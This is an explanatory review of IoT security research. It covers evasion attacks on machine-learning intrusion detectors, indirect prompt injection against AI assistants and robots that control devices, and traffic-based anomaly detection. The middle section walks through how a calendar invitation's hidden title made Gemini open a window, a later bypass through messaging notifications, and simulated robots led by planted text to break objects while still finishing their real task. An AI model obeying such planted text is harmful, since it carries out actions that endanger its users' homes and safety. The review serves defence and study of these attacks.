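Many published success rates were measured without meeting these conditions. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) explains that altering features directly in tests systematically overestimates what an attacker can achieve with real traffic. *Synthetic Network Packet Generation through Statistical Learning and Genetic Algorithms* (2026) notes that gradient methods produce samples that break the structural rules of legitimate traffic. Evasion is still possible under these conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues automatically altered malicious Android apps to evade both a well-known malware classifier and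 a hardened version of it, taking only a few minutes per app on average.

### Attacks without access to the model

An attacker who doesn't have the model can't calculate its gradient. One alternative is a query attack, in which the attacker sends the model many slightly different inputs and keeps the changes that bring its output closer to the one they want. The attacker has to see the outputs, which outsiders normally can't do when the detector is inside a company's network. A long series of similar inputs may also attract attention.

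The other option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, alters an input until the substitute misclassifies it, and then uses that input on the real target. This often works because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to fool one network, a differently trained network also misclassified them 40.9% of the time.

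### A transfer attack on IoT detectors

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, March 2026) tests such an attack on detectors for IoT networks. The attacker is an outsider who can find out roughly what devices the victim has and which features such detectors commonly use, but who doesn't know the victim's model or training data and can't see the detector's output.

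The attacker can alter a connection's duration and the numbers of packets and bytes sent. The victim's replies, the protocol and the port numbers stay fixed. The method shifts the three alterable features toward their averages in normal traffic until the substitute model classifies the connection as harmless. It doesn't use gradients, so it also works on decision trees, which don't provide useful ones.

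The researchers tested k-nearest neighbors, which classifies a connection by comparing it with the most similar stored examples, along with a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. They used two public datasets from a university test network, BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT, and gave half of each to the defender and half to the attacker. Without an attack, all the models scored above 90% on precision, recall and F1.

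XGBoost's detection rate for distributed denial-of-service attacks fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. For traffic from hidden remote-access programs, the detection rates of all four models fell from over 90% to under 10%. Other attacks were harder to disguise. The defender's models still detected 49 to 64% of the altered traffic, averaged over the four substitute models the attacker could use.

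The experiment favored the attacker in several ways. A real outsider wouldn't have half of the victim's dataset, and would have to imitate a network using public information. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes the same need for representative data in other attacks that avoid queries.

Debicha and colleagues also call the changes subtle because the average change in duration was only about 0.1 to 1 second on ToN-IoT. But adding one second to a half-second burst without adding packets cuts its packet rate by two-thirds. The researchers altered recorded feature values and report no test of the altered traffic against a live target, so it isn't clear how much damage the disguised floods could still do.

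Their defense is a filter in front of the main detector. It consists of 13 small detectors, each of which examines one feature and looks for signs of tampering. The filter gives more weight to those that proved reliable in testing, and combines their results either by averaging probabilities (Bayesian fusion) or by combining degrees of belief (Dempster-Shafer fusion). The table shows the average share of altered attacks that the system caught:

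| Defender's model | No filter | Bayesian fusion | Dempster-Shafer fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbors | 49% | 68% | 68% |
| Random forest | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 70% | 74% |

The filter helped on average, but it still let through more than a quarter of the altered attacks. In one case, where the attacker used a random forest as the substitute, the filter with Bayesian fusion lowered the decision tree's detection rate from 50% to 39%. The filter also made each decision take about 2.3 times as long as with a single classifier.

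Debicha and colleagues say their defense preserves performance on normal traffic because it leaves the main detector unchanged. However, the filter can wrongly reject harmless traffic, and they give no false-positive rate for it. They also trained and tested the filter on the same attack, so it might do worse against a different one.

### Do criminals need any of this?

Criminals rarely need such methods because simpler tricks work, according to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The researchers examined a security company's detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through 4,600 of them to find 100 that seemed designed to evade it. Most used simple tricks, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages),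 blurring its logo (23) or cropping the picture (20).

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that attackers used gradients, since a finished page doesn't reveal how someone made it. Their sample also contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would have missed any evasion that made the detector confident the page was harmless.

They also studied a contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. The two-person winning team needed only 320 queries, compared with 9,982 for the fourth-placed team, but submitted its last solution after 42 days. One person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. Skilled labor can thus cost an attacker more than computation.

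Real systems also surround their models with other defenses. At Facebook, an attacker has to get past checks for automated activity, fake accounts and unusual behavior before a model examines the content. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which check stopped them, so query attacks are much harder.

The best recent evidence that gradients can matter in practice comes from Gmail. Gmail used a model called Magika to identify the type of each attachment and send it to the right malware scanner. It ran Magika with the same parameters Google had published, so anyone could calculate the model's gradients. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, changed up to 13 bytes per file and fooled the model in 90% of cases without breaking the file format.

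With Google's permission, they then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. Besides using the gradient attack, they had to choose a file that common antivirus scanners didn't recognize and remove its file extension. The experiment shows that such an attack can succeed against a widely used service, though not whether criminals use it.

For network detectors, elShehaby and Matrawy still consider access to gradients highly unrealistic, because outsiders can't see or query the detectors. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that regular retraining makes attacks even harder. Debicha and colleagues' method needs neither gradients nor queries, which weakens the first argument, though its success depended on unusually good data.

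Attacks that use a model's gradients are probably a greater risk for models stored inside devices, because buyers can take the devices apart and get at the model. For most other IoT systems, attackers seem more likely to evade detection by scanning more slowly or blurring a logo.

### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training, which Nwokoye and colleagues tried against poisoning, is better known as a defense against evasion. During training, the defender attacks the model and teaches it the correct label for the altered inputs:

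$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner part finds the most harmful change within the limit $\epsilon$, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it. In the digit experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues found the changes with the single gradient step, and training on them cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Errors on normal digits also fell slightly. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate on altered digits at 86 to 90%.

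On harder tasks, this protection usually reduces accuracy on normal inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The robust models correctly classified 50 to 84% of normal pictures and 26 to 64% of attacked ones, while an ordinary reference model correctly classified 93.58% of normal pictures. One explanation, which *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarizes, is that ordinary models rely partly on faint patterns that predict the label well but that small changes can disrupt, and a robust model has to give up some of that information.

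Defenders can adjust this balance. A method called TRADES, which *SORA* (2026) describes, trains on normal inputs and adds a penalty if the model's answer changes under attack:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two answers are. A larger $\beta$ puts more emphasis on robustness, and a common setting is 6. Finding the worst change typically takes ten gradient steps for every training step, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The extra computation happens only during training, so the finished model runs no slower on a small device.

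The choice of method can matter as much as the balance. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two models that recognize a location from a picture. After three passes through the training data, plain adversarial training had lowered their normal accuracy by 9.5 and 6.9 percentage points, and a gentler method had lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4 points. The gentler method eventually reached 47.3% and 55.3% accuracy under attack, with a loss of less than 5 points in normal accuracy. Plain training exceeded those figures only with a loss of 13 to 14 points.

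Adversarial training also protects a model mainly against the kinds of attack used in the training. When Nasr and colleagues trained a version of Magika to withstand changes to 10 bytes, its accuracy on unaltered inputs fell from 99% to 97%. Training for 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered succeeded almost every time.

### Checks, secrets and groups of models

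Some input checks take very little computation. A router can reject a connection whose duration, packet count and packet rate contradict each other, or a file whose extension doesn't match its contents. Such checks stop changes that could not occur in real traffic, but they don't stop traffic that an attacker has actually sent.

A defender can also keep part of the system secret. When Nasr and colleagues simulated a private version of Magika, trained with different random settings, attacks designed on one substitute model succeeded only 35% of the time when they changed 10 bytes. Attackers who trained more substitutes and designed attacks to fool all of them regained most of the lost success rate.

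The researchers then scrambled each file with a secret key before the model read it, using a single round of AES encryption. Even an attacker with 512 substitutes had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling added less than a microsecond per file, and Gmail now uses it. More rounds would have reduced the model's accuracy considerably. This defense would be weaker in a camera, because a buyer might be able to extract the key along with the model.

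Combining several models forces the attacker to fool most of them. This helps most when the models make different mistakes, for instance because they use different features. Ten models of the same size need about ten times the computation of one for every decision, which is more than many small devices can handle. Using more substitute models also helps the attacker, because an input that fools many different models is more likely to fool the group.

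A smaller model may resist some attacks better and need less computation. elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks that detect network attacks. Networks with more layers were easier to fool, and so were those with many input features, as the linear example would suggest. A simple network resisted gradient attacks better than deeper networks that had undergone adversarial training.

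However, some networks were easier to fool with 12 features than with 30, probably because each feature had more influence on the result. They also detected unaltered attacks less well, with F1 scores of 96 to 98% instead of over 99%. elShehaby and Matrawy tested only gradient attacks that altered the features directly, so a simple network might still fail against a method that doesn't depend on gradients, such as Debicha and colleagues'.

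## Hidden instructions to AI assistants that control devices

If an AI assistant controls devices, an attacker can plant text that the assistant follows as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The text can arrive in an email, a calendar invitation or a web page, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the home network or any device on it.

### How a request becomes a command

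A language model can only produce text, so to let it control a home, developers give it a list of tools, which are small programs with a name and a description. The simulated smart-home assistant in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, has tools that change a device's state, show a camera's picture and unlock a door. When the user asks to turn on the living room lights, the model writes the name of the tool and the setting. An ordinary program reads this text and sends the command to the lights.

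LLM-controlled robots work in a similar way. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model breaks a request into steps, a translation module turns these into machine commands, and the motors carry them out. Sensors then send the result back to the model, which may change its plan.

The model works from one long sequence of text, called its context. This contains the developer's instructions $s$, the user's request $u$ and any data $d$ that the tools have fetched. The model draws its next output $a$ from a probability distribution that depends on all three:

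$$a \sim p_\theta(a \mid s, u, d)$$

An attacker who writes part of $d$ can therefore make a harmful command more likely. Developers can mark fetched text as data and train the model to ignore instructions in it, but the model may still follow them. Programmers can solve a similar problem with hidden commands in databases by sending the command and the data separately, but an ordinary language model has no separate channel for data.

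In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the assistant. In an indirect one, the attacker plants text where the assistant will read it later, and the user is the victim. Pictures and sound can also carry instructions. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026) points out that an assistant's microphone also picks up bystanders, television and synthetic speech. Even if the assistant can tell that someone is speaking to it, that person may not have permission to give the command.

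### From a calendar invitation to an open window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants. These used a central model, the orchestrator, that passed jobs to specialized agents for Google Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and phone apps. Google had built in two protections. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent's context stayed private. However, the orchestrator received every agent's output, and the attack used this route:

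1. The attacker sends the victim an invitation with instructions hidden in its title. This takes only the victim's email address, provided that the victim's calendar accepts invitations automatically.
2. The victim asks the assistant about upcoming events, and the calendar agent fetches the titles.
3. The agent's output carries the planted text into the orchestrator's context.
4. The victim makes an ordinary reply, such as thanking the assistant. The orchestrator then follows the planted text and starts the Google Home agent.
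5. Google Home sends a valid command, and the window opens.

The delay before the fourth step helps the attacker because a check on the victim's first request would find only a calendar lookup. Encrypting the command to the window doesn't protect the owner, since the command comes from the owner's own account.

The researchers also switched on a boiler and lights this way. Their 14 scenarios include deleting calendar events, locating the user, streaming video through Zoom and stealing emails. They did not demonstrate every scenario separately. They describe phishing and a self-spreading worm as extensions of other attacks, and they rely on an earlier researcher's work for the disinformation scenario. They give no success rates, so it's unclear how reliably the attacks worked.

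Nassi and colleagues rated the operational impact of controlling appliances as minor, because the user can close the window or switch off the boiler. But a threat's overall impact is the highest of its financial, operational, safety and privacy ratings. An open window could allow a burglar to enter or someone to photograph the resident, so they rated the overall risk of an attacker controlling the window as critical. They rated the risk for the boiler and lights as high.

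The paper puts 73% of the threats at high to critical risk, although its own list gives 10 of 14, or 71%. The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each rated from 0 to 3: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user involvement. By the paper's description, the calendar attacks score

$$\frac{3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2}{6} = 2.5$$

Anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". The score reflects how easy an attack is, not how often criminals try it.

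The researchers expect their recommended defenses to lower the score to 1.17, just below the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely", which would lower the window's risk to medium. One more point on any factor would raise the risk to high. The scores are the researchers' judgments, and they did not test the defenses.

### Google's fixes and later attacks

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Before they published in August, Google had added confirmations for sensitive actions such as device control, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google says these defenses worked when it repeated the original attacks and many variations, but it gives no figures.

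By August 17, 2025, Yair's company had found and reported a way around the fixes. Notifications from messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack could carry the hidden instructions (SafeBreach, 2026). SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reports that this attack could also control devices through Google Home. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* explains that the user heard a harmless question, while the assistant took the answer as consent to something else. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google confirmed in November 2025 that improved classifiers had mitigated the attack.

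Newer models resist such attacks better, but not completely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its overall ability. The contest covered tool use, coding and computer use. Attackers could see the whole conversation, which an outsider usually can't.

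Even a 0.5% success rate is a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have about a 39% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but sending another invitation takes almost no effort. Google's security team doesn't expect a permanent fix. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

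### An attack in stages

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, compare these attacks to malware that advances in stages. They divide an attack into seven, five of which occur in the calendar attack:

| Stage | What happens | In the calendar attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's context | The assistant reads the event's title |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past a restriction | The delay avoids the limits on starting other agents |
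| Reconnaissance | The model searches for useful files or tools | Not used |
| Persistence | The text survives beyond one conversation | The event stays in the calendar |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions later | Not used |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, apps or people | It moves from the calendar to Google Home |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | The window opens |

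The researchers reviewed 36 studies and incidents. None of the three from 2023 went beyond three stages, while 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 reached at least four. The increase may partly reflect which attacks researchers chose to demonstrate, since the review covers prominent cases rather than a random sample.

Brodt and colleagues recommend assuming that planted text will sometimes get in and trying to stop the later stages of the attack. In a home, for instance, the window would stay shut if text read by the calendar agent could not start the Google Home agent. Most existing defenses target the first two stages. The review lists only three defenses against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance.

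### Robots in a simulated kitchen

Planted text can also spread from one robot to another. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) reports 252 trials with simulated robots in a household kitchen, using the language model GPT-4o-mini. In the main task, the robots had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The planted text was meant to make them break a mug and an egg instead. The researchers added it either to the task description or to a robot's observations, as if the robot had read a printed notice through its camera. They skipped the text recognition step, so the attack would probably succeed less often with a real camera.

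With one robot, a plainly worded instruction caused 50% of the intended breakages when placed in the task description but only 20% when placed in the observations, so the model made some distinction between instructions and data. More persuasive wording largely removed this difference, causing up to 70% of the breakages through the observations. A longer attack, putting a knife in a microwave, was harder. With instructions in the observations, the robot completed an average of 15% of the four steps, compared with 63% of the breakages for the same kinds of wording.

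In the trials with several robots, a single call to the model chose all their actions. When the researchers planted text only in the first robot's observations, the second robot acted on it in all five runs, but text in the second robot's observations never affected the first. Three-robot trials showed the same pattern. The researchers think this is because the model chooses the first robot's action before it reaches the second robot's text, but that is doubtful, since a language model receives the whole prompt before it writes anything.

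In 13 of 30 attacked runs with several robots, the robots completed both the original task and the attacker's, so someone who checked only the original task would have found nothing wrong.

As a defense, the researchers used a separate model call for each robot, containing only that robot's observations. The second robot acted on the planted text in three of five runs with shared calls and in none of the five with separate calls. The robots still achieved 50% of the attacker's goals, down from 90%, because the first robot still read the text. A more elaborate attack reached the second robot through the robots' shared memory and made it break the egg in one of five runs.

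Nagaraja and colleagues did not measure how often the defense blocked legitimate actions. The share of food put away fell from 80% to 60%, but with five runs this could easily be chance.

### Telling a command from a television

An assistant can also mistake ordinary speech or text for a command when no attacker is involved. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, recorded 17 short scenes to test whether an assistant can tell a real command from television speech, text on a screen or a conversation between people. The assistant should act in only three scenes, one of which shows a person falling. It should do nothing in the other 14, though in one of them it might ask the user instead.

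| System | Wrongly acted (of 14) | Correctly acted (of 3) | Wrongly blocked (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Vision model with speech transcripts | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Audio-visual model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One model judging two others | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The simple detectors react to wake words, body positions or words on a screen. The researchers wrote down what these detectors would do instead of running them. Every AI configuration missed the fall. The audio-visual model blocked no genuine commands because it asked the user about 16 of the 17 scenes.

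Replacing the detectors with the vision model cut wrong actions from 14 to none, but it also blocked everything the user needed. A system that always refused would be right in 14 of the 17 scenes (82%), compared with 76.5% for the vision model. Zhang and colleagues therefore report wrong actions and missed commands separately.

The researchers suggest sending each decision to whichever system handles it better. For example, a motion sensor could detect a possible fall and a model could then check for a false alarm. Always choosing correctly between the detectors and the vision model would give the right answer 94.1% of the time, but they haven't built a system that makes this choice. Only three of the scenes involve commands from a screen or a television, so the benchmark provides little evidence about deliberate attacks. The vision model also needs about 60 gigabytes of graphics memory,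 far more than a home device has.

### Filters and training

A filter checks incoming text for hidden instructions before the assistant acts on it. Users notice the filter only if it removes a genuine message. Attackers can reword their text to get past it, so developers have to keep updating it.

Developers can also train the model itself to resist hidden instructions. SecurityWeek reports that Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on automatically generated attacks so that it would ignore embedded instructions and carry out the user's request. This adds no steps for the user either, but the contest results suggest that training makes successful attacks rarer without eliminating them. Neither a filter nor training limits the damage once an attack succeeds.

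*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared a filter called PromptArmor with CaMeL, a system that separates untrusted text from the part that issues commands:

| Defense | GPT-4o mini: attacks succeeded | GPT-4o mini: tasks completed | Llama: attacks succeeded | Llama: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 70% | 25% | 35% |
| PromptArmor | 12.5% | 75% | 5% | 35% |
| CaMeL | 5% | 32.5% | 2.5% | 25% |

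The filter stopped most attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed. CaMeL stopped more attacks, but it also prevented more than half of the tasks that GPT-4o mini could otherwise complete. The results differ in steps of 2.5 percentage points, which suggests about 40 test cases, so small differences mean little.

### Limiting what a fooled assistant can do

Separation uses one model to plan from the user's request and a second model, which has no tools, to read untrusted text. The second model can extract a date from an invitation but can't open a window, even if it follows instructions hidden in the invitation. The separation has to last for the whole conversation because, as Brodt and colleagues explain, attackers developed delayed actions to get around systems that fix a plan before reading untrusted text. Separation can't guarantee that the data are right. If the user asks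 the assistant to set the heating to a temperature given in an email, whoever wrote the email still chooses the temperature.

Narrow permissions limit which tools an assistant can use for each task. In tests on the model DeepSeek, *IterInject* (2026) found that standard attacks succeeded 32.9% of the time without a defense. Repeating the user's instructions reduced this to 12.7%, a detector to 3.3% and a filter on the available tools to 0.4%. The tests covered tasks such as banking and travel, not home devices, but limiting tools in the same way would stop a calendar request from opening a window. A request such as "get the house ready for the night" is harder to restrict because it may legitimately involve the lights, heating and locks.

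Permissions can also depend on where an instruction came from. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) labels a timed physical switch as highly sensitive and trusted, and music playback as low-sensitivity and unfiltered. A program outside the model can use such labels to keep untrusted text from operating the switch.

Limiting how long an assistant has access also helps. The assistant in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) needs a temporary token for every tool, which the user can revoke at any time. A valid token gives broad access, so the developers also wrote the tools by hand and left out critical devices, which the user has to operate some other way.

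Permissions do not ensure that the assistant does what the user wants. As *AC4A* (2026) explains, access control can only keep the assistant's actions within the allowed set. If the user has allowed it to open windows, planted text may still make it open one at the wrong time.

Asking the user to confirm an action can prevent this, but it interrupts them. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) recommends letting the assistant control lights and air conditioning automatically while requiring strong confirmation for door locks. Confirming every change to a lamp would be tiresome, and people who see the same question dozens of times a day may approve it without reading it.

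The attack on Gemini's confirmations suggests that the model shouldn't write the confirmation question or interpret the user's answer. A fixed program could instead show the exact device and action on the user's phone, with buttons to allow or refuse. Nassi and colleagues also recommend telling users what the assistant has done and offering a way to reverse it. That may be enough for a lamp, but not for a window, because a burglar could get in before the user closes it.

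## Detecting attacks from the behaviour of devices

An attacker who gets past a device's passwords and permissions usually wants to use the device, and using it tends to change its network traffic. A thermostat that normally sends its maker's server a short report every minute might suddenly contact hundreds of unknown addresses. Software on the network can detect this without running anything on the thermostat.

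This kind of detection suits IoT devices better than laptops. A laptop's owner may install a game, join a video call and back up photographs on the same day, so almost any traffic could be legitimate. *N-BaIoT* (Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues, 2018) argues that devices built for one task use fewer protocols and vary less, so unusual behaviour should stand out. The paper's results suggest that this depends on the device. Of the nine devices tested, a baby monitor had the highest false-positive rate, even though it supplied the most training data. It also had the most functions, including an intercom and sensors for motion, sound, light, temperature and humidity.

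### From packets to an alarm

The detector needs a copy of the traffic, which an office or factory can get from the switch that connects its devices. Software then groups the packets into flows. A flow consists of packets sent between the same two addresses and ports using the same protocol.

The software calculates features for each flow or time window. In a normal minute, the thermostat might send 4 packets of 150 bytes to one address. While searching for new victims, it might send 300 packets of 60 bytes to 290 addresses. Encryption hides what the packets contain but not their number, size or timing, so these features still work. Meidan and colleagues calculated 23 features over each of five windows, from a tenth of a second to one minute, for a total of 115. The short windows reveal sudden bursts quickly, and the long ones show activity with pauses.

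Traffic that is normal for a camera would be suspicious from a thermostat, so the system also has to identify each device. Ciechonski, Palmese and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage IoT Device Identification Using Passive Network Traffic Analysis*, told 37 devices apart with up to 99% accuracy from the first few seconds of traffic after each joined the network. Watching for longer did not reliably improve accuracy, because devices behave most distinctively while starting up. Even at 99% accuracy, the system would misidentify about 100 devices in a network of 10,000 and compare their traffic with that of the wrong kind of device.

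Device identification may also work less well on a new network. *Generalizable IoT Traffic Representations for Cross-Network Device Identification* (2026) tested this with 18 million flows from several years and environments and found that larger pretrained models were not necessarily more robust.

Finally, a model turns the features into a score, and the system raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless traffic.

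### Known attacks and normal behavior

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two basic strategies for detecting attacks. Signature detection looks for patterns already identified as malicious, while anomaly detection treats anything unusual for a device or user as suspect.

Signature systems rely on long lists of rules. In *Kitsune*, Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) compared their anomaly detector with a signature program that had 13,465 rules. They write that signature programs have a much lower false-positive rate but can't recognize unknown threats.

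A classifier trained on labeled attacks works much like signature detection, but it learns the patterns from examples. It can name the attack, which helps the operator decide what to do. However, an ordinary classifier has to assign all traffic to the classes it knows, so it may label a new attack as normal. A model of normal behavior doesn't need examples of attacks and may catch a new one, but it can only report that a device such as a thermostat is doing something unusual, which could be due to a botnet or a new feature.

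### How an autoencoder recognizes something unusual

The autoencoder, which researchers also use to check sensor readings, learns what is normal by compressing data and rebuilding them. Its encoder $g$ turns a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $z$, and its decoder $h$ tries to recover the original:

$$z = g(x), \qquad \hat{x} = h(z)$$

Training uses only clean traffic and adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt features as close as possible to the originals:

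$$\min_{g,\,h} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - h(g(x_i)) \rVert^2$$

Since $z$ is too short to hold everything, the network has to rely on regularities in normal traffic. Traffic without those regularities comes out wrong. The detector measures the error over the $n$ features and flags the traffic if the error exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{n}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 > \tau$$

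Suppose a thermostat's traffic has two features, the number of packets and the number of bytes, both scaled from 0 to 1. They normally rise and fall together, so a very simple autoencoder can store their average and use it to rebuild both.

| Traffic | Packets, bytes | Rebuilt as | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal minute | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.0025 |
| Search for victims with many tiny packets | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.16 |
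| Flood of normal-sized packets | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |

Meidan and colleagues set the threshold at the average error on clean data plus one standard deviation. If the average error and the standard deviation are both 0.002 here, the threshold is 0.004. The detector flags the search but misses the flood, because it has learned only how the two features relate, not how large they normally are. Real autoencoders use more features and more complex functions, so they often rebuild extreme values badly, but they are not guaranteed to do so.

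### Two detectors from 2018

Meidan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of nine devices, then infected all nine with Bashlite and seven with Mirai as well. The autoencoders detected every attack, on average within 0.17 seconds. The attacks were scans and floods, which produce a lot of unusual traffic.

When the detector classified each packet separately, it wrongly flagged about 5 to 7% of normal packets. The researchers therefore had it raise an alarm only when it flagged most of the packets in a consecutive run of 20 to 82, depending on the device. This reduced the average false-positive rate to 0.7%, compared with 2.6 to 8.6% for three older methods.

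The vote would have worked even better if the errors had been independent. With a 6% chance of error per packet, a majority of 20 packets would be wrong less than once in 100 million votes. The false flags probably came in runs, for instance when someone used a function that the autoencoder had rarely seen.

Mirsky and colleagues designed Kitsune for cheap routers. It sorts the features into related groups and gives each group its own small autoencoder. A final autoencoder learns how the errors of the small ones normally vary together, so it can detect when two errors stop rising together as usual. Kitsune learns from each packet once and then discards it. On a Raspberry Pi, splitting the work among 35 small autoencoders raised its speed from about 1,000 to 5,400 packets a second.

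Kitsune detected attacks nearly as well as methods that could study the stored data repeatedly, and sometimes better. One measure was the share of malicious packets it caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Even at that rate, it would wrongly flag about 17 packets a minute from one of the cameras in the test, which sent about 290 packets a second.

### Networks that the detector has never seen

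Both detectors learned what was normal on the same network where the researchers tested them. A company that sells a ready-trained detector needs it to work on its customers' networks too.

In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) tested whether a decision tree and three small neural networks could detect attacks on networks they hadn't been trained on. They trained all four models on Edge-IIoTset, an industrial dataset also used in the poisoning studies. Every model had an F1 score of about 0.97 on records from that dataset that weren't used in training. Without retraining, the scores fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on data from a second network and to between 0.09 and 0.13 on data from a third.

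On the third network, the decision tree caught 97.6% of the attacks, but only 7.2% of its alarms were real. Attacks made up 7.3% of all records, so flagging records at random would have worked just as well. The tree must have flagged about 99% of the records.

The tree had learned a shortcut. Its most influential feature was whether a record lacked a destination port, which was true of 40.5% of the attack records in the training data but fewer than 0.5% of those from the other two networks. Hakim and colleagues could use only 16 coarse features because the datasets had little else in common, and the third network's data lacked four of the 16, so a detector with more detailed data might do better. Further training with labeled records from the second network helped two of the models considerably and one slightly, but didn't help the fourth.

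In *BRIDGE and TCH-Net*, Bhilwarawala, Rongmei and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on four of five datasets and tested it on the fifth, using up to 46 features. Its F1 score averaged 0.56 on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.83 on familiar ones. Five other neural networks averaged between 0.39 and 0.47.

Even 0.56 is too flattering. On two of the unfamiliar datasets, the detector had an F1 score of 0.60 but its answers had no correlation with the correct ones. If a share $p$ of the records are attacks, a program that calls everything an attack scores

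$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which is 0.60 when $p$ is 43%. The detector was probably doing something very similar.

Random forests can also perform poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), random forests were 95.08% accurate on one dataset and 99.79% accurate on another. Accuracy fell below 40% when the researchers trained on either dataset and tested on the other.

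A model of normal behavior avoids part of this problem because it can be retrained on each network, but it then needs clean traffic from each one.

### Do language models do better?

Researchers have also trained language models to classify traffic written out as text. *Agentic AI and Large Language Models for Autonomous IoT Cybersecurity* (Nageshwaran and Ezekiel, 2026) surveys detectors with reported accuracies of 98% or more. The model with the 98% figure was trained and tested on records from the same dataset, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would work on other networks.

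*Lightweight LLMs for Network Attack Detection in IoT Networks* (Sudasinghe, Liyanage and Pussewalage, 2026) compared four language models with older methods on 23 types of attack and normal traffic. The best language model, with 1 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 0.712, while a random forest had 0.716. The language model also labeled 52 of 100 normal samples as attacks.

The language model took 235 seconds to classify the 2,400 test records, compared with 0.02 seconds for the random forest. At 235 seconds per 2,400 records, it would need more than 11 days to classify one day of traffic on a network with 10 million flows a day. A language model could still examine the few flows that a faster detector has flagged.

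Sudasinghe and colleagues also report 42.63% accuracy on ten attack types that were absent from training. However, for each record the model received the three most similar examples from a labeled collection, which contained 700 examples of each of these attacks. The test therefore shows that the model can use new labeled examples without retraining, but not that it can recognize an attack nobody has labeled yet.

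*Data-Efficient Unknown Attack Detection in IoT Networks Using Pretrained Language Models* (Ali, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of detecting unknown attacks. The system learns from 100 labeled samples of normal traffic and of each known attack, then measures how closely new traffic resembles them. If the similarity is too low, it reports an unknown attack. To set the similarity threshold, the researchers treated each known attack in turn as unknown.

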